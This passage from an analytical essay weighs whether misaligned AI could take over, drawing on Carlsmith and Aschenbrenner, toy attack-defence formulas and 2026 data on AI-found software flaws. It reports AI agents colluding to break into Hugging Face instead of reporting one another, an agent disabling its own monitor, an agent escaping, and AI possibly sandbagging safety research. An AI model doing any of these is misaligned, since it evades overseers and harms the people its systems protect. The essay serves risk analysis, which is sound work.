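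Most irreversible cases would not be takeovers. Deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, for example, is irreversible. A takeover would probably require many actions with a common purpose, and random lapses are unlikely to add up to one. The risk of takeover therefore depends heavily on whether the remaining misbehaviour is scattered or concentrated. Suppose two models each misbehave on one task in a million. One does so at random, while the other does so whenever it has a chance to disable the people overseeing it. Only the second has a consistent aim that could lead to a takeover.

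In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) thinks rare misbehaviour could account for a lot of the danger. He gives a 90% chance that, on the vast majority of inputs, today's systems reasonably balance what developers and users intend. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that this will remain true of early superintelligent systems. Even then, he currently believes the existential risk from misalignment would be above 10% because of what the systems do on the few remaining inputs.

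Owen Cotton-Barratt disagrees in the same discussion. He thinks most of the risk comes from AI that consistently has large unintended goals, although systems that rarely have bad goals make such an AI significantly more likely. For instance, a system that behaves well almost all the time might misbehave while training its successor.

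## Defenders who use the same advanced AI

A misaligned AI able to attempt a takeover would probably not be the only capable AI. The research that produced it would also have given companies and governments better tools for finding security flaws, watching other systems and planning a response.

Carlsmith points out that an AI's success in seizing power depends on the opposition as well as on its own abilities. A system that could break into almost any computer of 2021 might fail against the defences of its own time. A system that outperforms the best individual experts may still not outperform the best organisations, especially if they have AI they can trust. Some routes to power would also be hard to hide, since developing new technology can take laboratories, factories and workers.

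### Aschenbrenner's case for easy correction

In a 2021 review of Carlsmith's report, Leopold Aschenbrenner explained why he put the chance that serious failures would grow into permanent disempowerment at 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. Open Philanthropy published the review with Carlsmith's replies.

Aschenbrenner sees society as a collection of untrustworthy agents that keep one another in check. He describes China as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and observes that its rivals have still contained it. He expected misaligned AI to meet similar resistance. Specialised AI would defend computers against hacking, and people could order one AI to fight another, for example by countering its disinformation. Since AI depends on computing hardware, a navy could stop chip shipments, and missiles could destroy data centres. After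 a frightening failure, people could ban the most dangerous systems and use safer ones to work on alignment.

He thought this could fail if one system's capabilities suddenly jumped far ahead, or if many different systems deceived people in the same way for years. He found the second hard to believe, partly because rival countries would have to put very similar AI in charge of their armed forces.

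Carlsmith replied that competition between AI systems doesn't necessarily protect people. People compete fiercely and no single person rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens. He imagined powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check indefinitely while people lost influence over all of them. Competition helps people only if they and the AI they control are strong enough to take part.

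He also doubted that controlling hardware would be so easy. Once trained, a system could be dangerous with a small share of the world's chips, which it might buy, steal or persuade someone to provide. And if people ordered one misaligned AI to fight another, they would have to control it well enough to get a result they liked. They would be tempted to help it win by giving it more resources and freedom, which are what a power-seeking system seeks.

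Carlsmith found some comfort in a world with many AI systems. He expected people and misaligned systems to bargain in complicated ways rather than face each other as two united sides. He also thought it would help if one AI truthfully exposed another's deception. But he considered such measures temporary unless people also learned to build aligned systems that could compete with misaligned ones.

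In his review, Aschenbrenner suggests another negative correlation, in which the worse an AI's aims are, the less likely people are to fail to stop it. People would fight hardest against an AI with terrible aims, so one that took over anyway would probably be only slightly misaligned. It might maximise economic output but neglect opera. This is one reason he gave only a 50% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 95%.

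This works if people can recognise terrible aims and act in response. Suppose ten slightly misaligned systems and ten terrible ones each try to take over, every one in a different possible future. If people stop two of the first group and nine of the second, eight of the nine successful takeovers are by slightly misaligned systems. If people stop five of each, only half of the successful takeovers are. Carlsmith expects most successful takeovers to happen because people can't stop them, rather than because people don't object, in which case success is weak evidence of how bad the aims are. Scheming would weaken the correlation further by hiding the worst aims until it was too late.

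### A toy contest

A simple formula shows what defenders gain from having the same AI. If attackers have strength a and defenders have strength d, suppose that an attack succeeds with probability

a / (a + d)

This is a toy model, since nobody can measure the strengths of a misaligned AI and of humanity in common units. With a = 1 and d = 9, the attack has a 10% chance of success. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor doesn't change that chance.

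| Situation | Attackers | Defenders | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI improves | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Only the attackers gain, tenfold | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Both sides gain tenfold | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Attackers gain tenfold, defenders twentyfold | 10 | 180 | 5% |

The defenders' AI is valuable here because without it the risk would rise to 53%. But if both sides gain equally, it only cancels the attackers' gains, so progress in AI makes failed correction less likely only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

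Defenders may gain less from advanced AI than the attacker does. Carlsmith notes that an alignment tax would handicap people who defended themselves with carefully aligned AI. If safety measures halved the defenders' strength in the third row, from 90 to 45, the attack's chance of success would rise to 18%.

### When the defenders' AI joins the attack

The table assumes that the defenders' AI stays on their side. Suppose instead that all their strength comes from AI and that a share s of it sides with the attacker. The attack then succeeds with probability

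(a + sd) / (a + d)

| Share of the defenders' AI that changes sides | Chance that the attack succeeds, with a = 1 and d = 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A tenth | 19% |
| Half | 55% |
| All | 100% |

An AI that changes sides does more harm than one that stops working, because it strengthens the attack as well as weakening the defence. If half of the defenders' AI refused to fight but didn't help the attacker, the attacker's chance of success would be 18% instead of 55%.

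The existence of an attacker is also evidence about s. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that the alignment of different systems would be correlated because developers either know how to build aligned systems or they don't. Suppose these two possibilities are equally likely, and that 5% of systems are misaligned if developers know how and 80% if they don't. The expected share of misaligned systems is then 42.5%. But if a randomly chosen system turns out to be misaligned, the probability that developers don't know how rises to 94%, and the expected share of misaligned systems among the rest rises to 76%.

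If every misaligned system joined the attack, the toy model would give a 48% chance of success with the average share and 78% with the updated one. Defenders would have the weakest protection in the worlds where they needed it most. The mechanism that was supposed to create a negative correlation between misalignment and failed correction would create a positive one.

However, a misaligned AI doesn't have to join every attack. Carlsmith distinguishes systems that are misaligned for the same reason from systems that actively cooperate. Two AIs with different aims might each prefer human control to the other's victory, so s could be well below the share of misaligned systems. Cooperation would be more likely among similar systems.

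The incidents of 2026 give some reason to worry about this. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face instead of reporting one another. The agent that removed its own monitor in October is a milder example, since it disabled a defence without joining anyone else's attack. But these agents were pursuing ordinary tasks, and cooperating to cheat on an evaluation is much easier than agreeing on what to do with the world.

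### Why the size of both sides matters

In the toy contest, only the ratio of the two sides' strengths matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the absolute levels often matter too. They use contest success functions, which give the expected success of an attack for any pair of investments, to study what happens as both sides invest more.

Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border does little good because attackers can go around it, but if both sides double their spending, the defender may be able to finish it. The Maginot Line, France's eastern fortifications, did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Cost was a significant reason for the gap, so France might have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

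Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to software. A zero-day is a security flaw that the software's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, and the two sides search independently. Attackers can use a flaw only if defenders have missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

| Flaws that each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws that only the attackers know |
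|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so giving both better tools helps attackers. As the tools keep improving, defenders eventually find nearly every flaw and leave little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect ground invasions to follow the same pattern, with growth favouring offence first and defence later. If the pattern holds for AI, shared progress could make the world more dangerous for a while before making it safer, and a misaligned AI might appear during the dangerous period.

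The pattern isn't universal. In missile defence, a ship can't cover the whole sky with interceptors. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, an average of two missiles get through when ten are fired at ten interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 are fired at 100. More weapons on both sides may therefore keep helping the attacker. A misaligned AI could also choose among many routes to power, including persuasion and bribery, so a decisive advantage in software security wouldn't protect people against all of them.

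If defenders use AI similar to the attackers', it could help them find the flaws that attackers find, though the similarity also makes their AI less trustworthy as an ally. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may find many of the same flaws. If each side independently finds 50 of 100 flaws, there will be about 25 that only attackers find, but if both find the same 50, there will be none.

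But the software model assumes that defenders fix everything they find and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If both sides found all 100 flaws and defenders fixed only 12, attackers could still use 88.

### Software flaws in 2026

Defenders found software flaws faster than they fixed them in 2026. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also used Claude models to search open-source projects itself. By 2 November, these searches had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94% of those were real.

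Repairs were much slower. In its vulnerability dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to software maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, or 12%. The share was lower, about 4%, in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, where the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026).

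The dashboard and the ledger had differed before. When the project was nearly five months old, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard but only 202 in the ledger, and couldn't reconcile the two counts. By either count, most of the reported flaws were still unpatched.

The backlog grew even as repairs sped up. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a passage from its dashboard quoted on the security site Openwall (2026). By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that the outside firms had confirmed had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic says that human checking is the rate-limiting step.

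The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. But exaggerated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

Large companies that repair their own products seem to be doing better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Defenders can therefore quickly fix the flaws that AI finds when they have the staff and control the code.

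It is less clear whether attackers have gained. Developers and researchers had published more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, about twice as many as in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the share attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws therefore also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400.

Another measure, the number of flaws exploited in attacks, is more favourable to defenders. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports an analysis by Cisco's security researchers which found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. Attackers had already exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws covered by Microsoft's October release.

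The effects of AI itself are hard to isolate. In July, a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). But by the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation too.

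Cisco's researchers expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has searched through old code. This leveling off would be the start of the saturation in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The saturation would last only if defenders found flaws faster than developers added them, and AI now writes a lot of new code.

None of these counts measures the most important quantity in the model, the number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. A misaligned AI might also need only a few flaws it can exploit well. The figures are much better evidence that AI can find flaws for defenders than that it has made their systems hard to break into.

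### Who gets the strongest models first

Defenders benefit from a new model only once they have access to it and use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations in April 2026, and later added 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Cyber Magazine (2026). This gives the partners time to repair their software before attackers have similar models. Other organisations have to wait for the model or for someone else's patches. Anthropic warns that even after a patch is available, it may not be widely installed.

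Slow adopters matter because attackers can choose their targets. In the toy contest, an attacker whose strength has grown tenfold has a 10% chance against a defender who has kept up and 53% against one who hasn't. If 95 of 100 organisations keep up, the attacker's average chance is about 12%, but an attacker who can identify the other five has a 53% chance against each of them. A breach is much more dangerous if the victim runs large computing clusters or has access to other organisations' systems.

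Giving defenders early access works better against human criminals than against a misaligned AI. Criminals usually can't use a model until it is on sale or stolen. A misaligned model can misbehave during training, as some of OpenAI's did in 2026, before any partner can use it for defense.

The developer is therefore the first line of defence, and it may have to choose between an older AI it trusts and the new one. Suppose the new model would give the developer a strength of 90 against an attacker with a strength of 10, while the older model would give it only 30. With the older model, the attack has a 25% chance of success. The new model is safer only if less than a sixth of its strength would go over to the attacker, which is a strong assumption if the attacker is itself a copy of the new model.

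### AI for safety research and monitoring

Defenders can also use AI to make other AI safer. Carlsmith's March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up the research that produces more capable AI. In the other, people use AI to improve safety, which then lets them use more capable systems safely. Carlsmith wants the second loop to outpace or restrain the first.

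He suggests that besides helping with alignment, AI could improve forecasts of risk, check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to slow down, or develop faster medical tests in case a rogue system released a biological weapon. It might also prove mathematically that important software is secure, which would remove many flaws without anyone having to find each one.

AI may not speed up capability research and safety research equally. Suppose that, without help from AI, dangerous systems are six years away and adequate safety methods are five, so the safety methods arrive a year early. If AI makes capability research three times faster and safety research twice as fast, dangerous systems arrive in two years and the safety methods in two and a half, which is six months too late.

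Carlsmith places some of his hope in a "sweet spot", a period when AI can radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity. Fast progress would shorten this period, but better defences could lengthen it by raising the capability AI would need to take over. Slowing development during the sweet spot would also be more useful than slowing it earlier, because people could spend the extra time working with very capable AI.

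However, there may be no sweet spot if systems that could help this much could also take over. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection, along with two others: people may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety research is good, and a misaligned AI may deliberately do safety research badly while working well on making AI more capable.

AI's work is easier to check in security than in alignment. A firm can confirm a software flaw by reproducing it, which is how outside experts could establish that 94% of the findings they reviewed were real. Nobody has an equally direct way to confirm that a future model won't seek power when it gets the chance. AI's success at finding software flaws therefore doesn't show that it can solve alignment.

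Some people conclude that safety research has to make radical progress without relying on AI. Carlsmith understands the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to hold a version of this view. They want a long pause in AI development so that people can find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help before seriously trying to use it, especially since a long global pause would be hard to achieve. But he also worries that the prospect of such help could become an excuse for rushing AI development, or that tools built for safety could accelerate capability research.

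AI already helps with monitoring, and OpenAI's system quickly detected the agent that escaped in September. Anthropic is trying a different approach that uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

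They could still be valuable as a second line, if they catch cases that other monitors miss.
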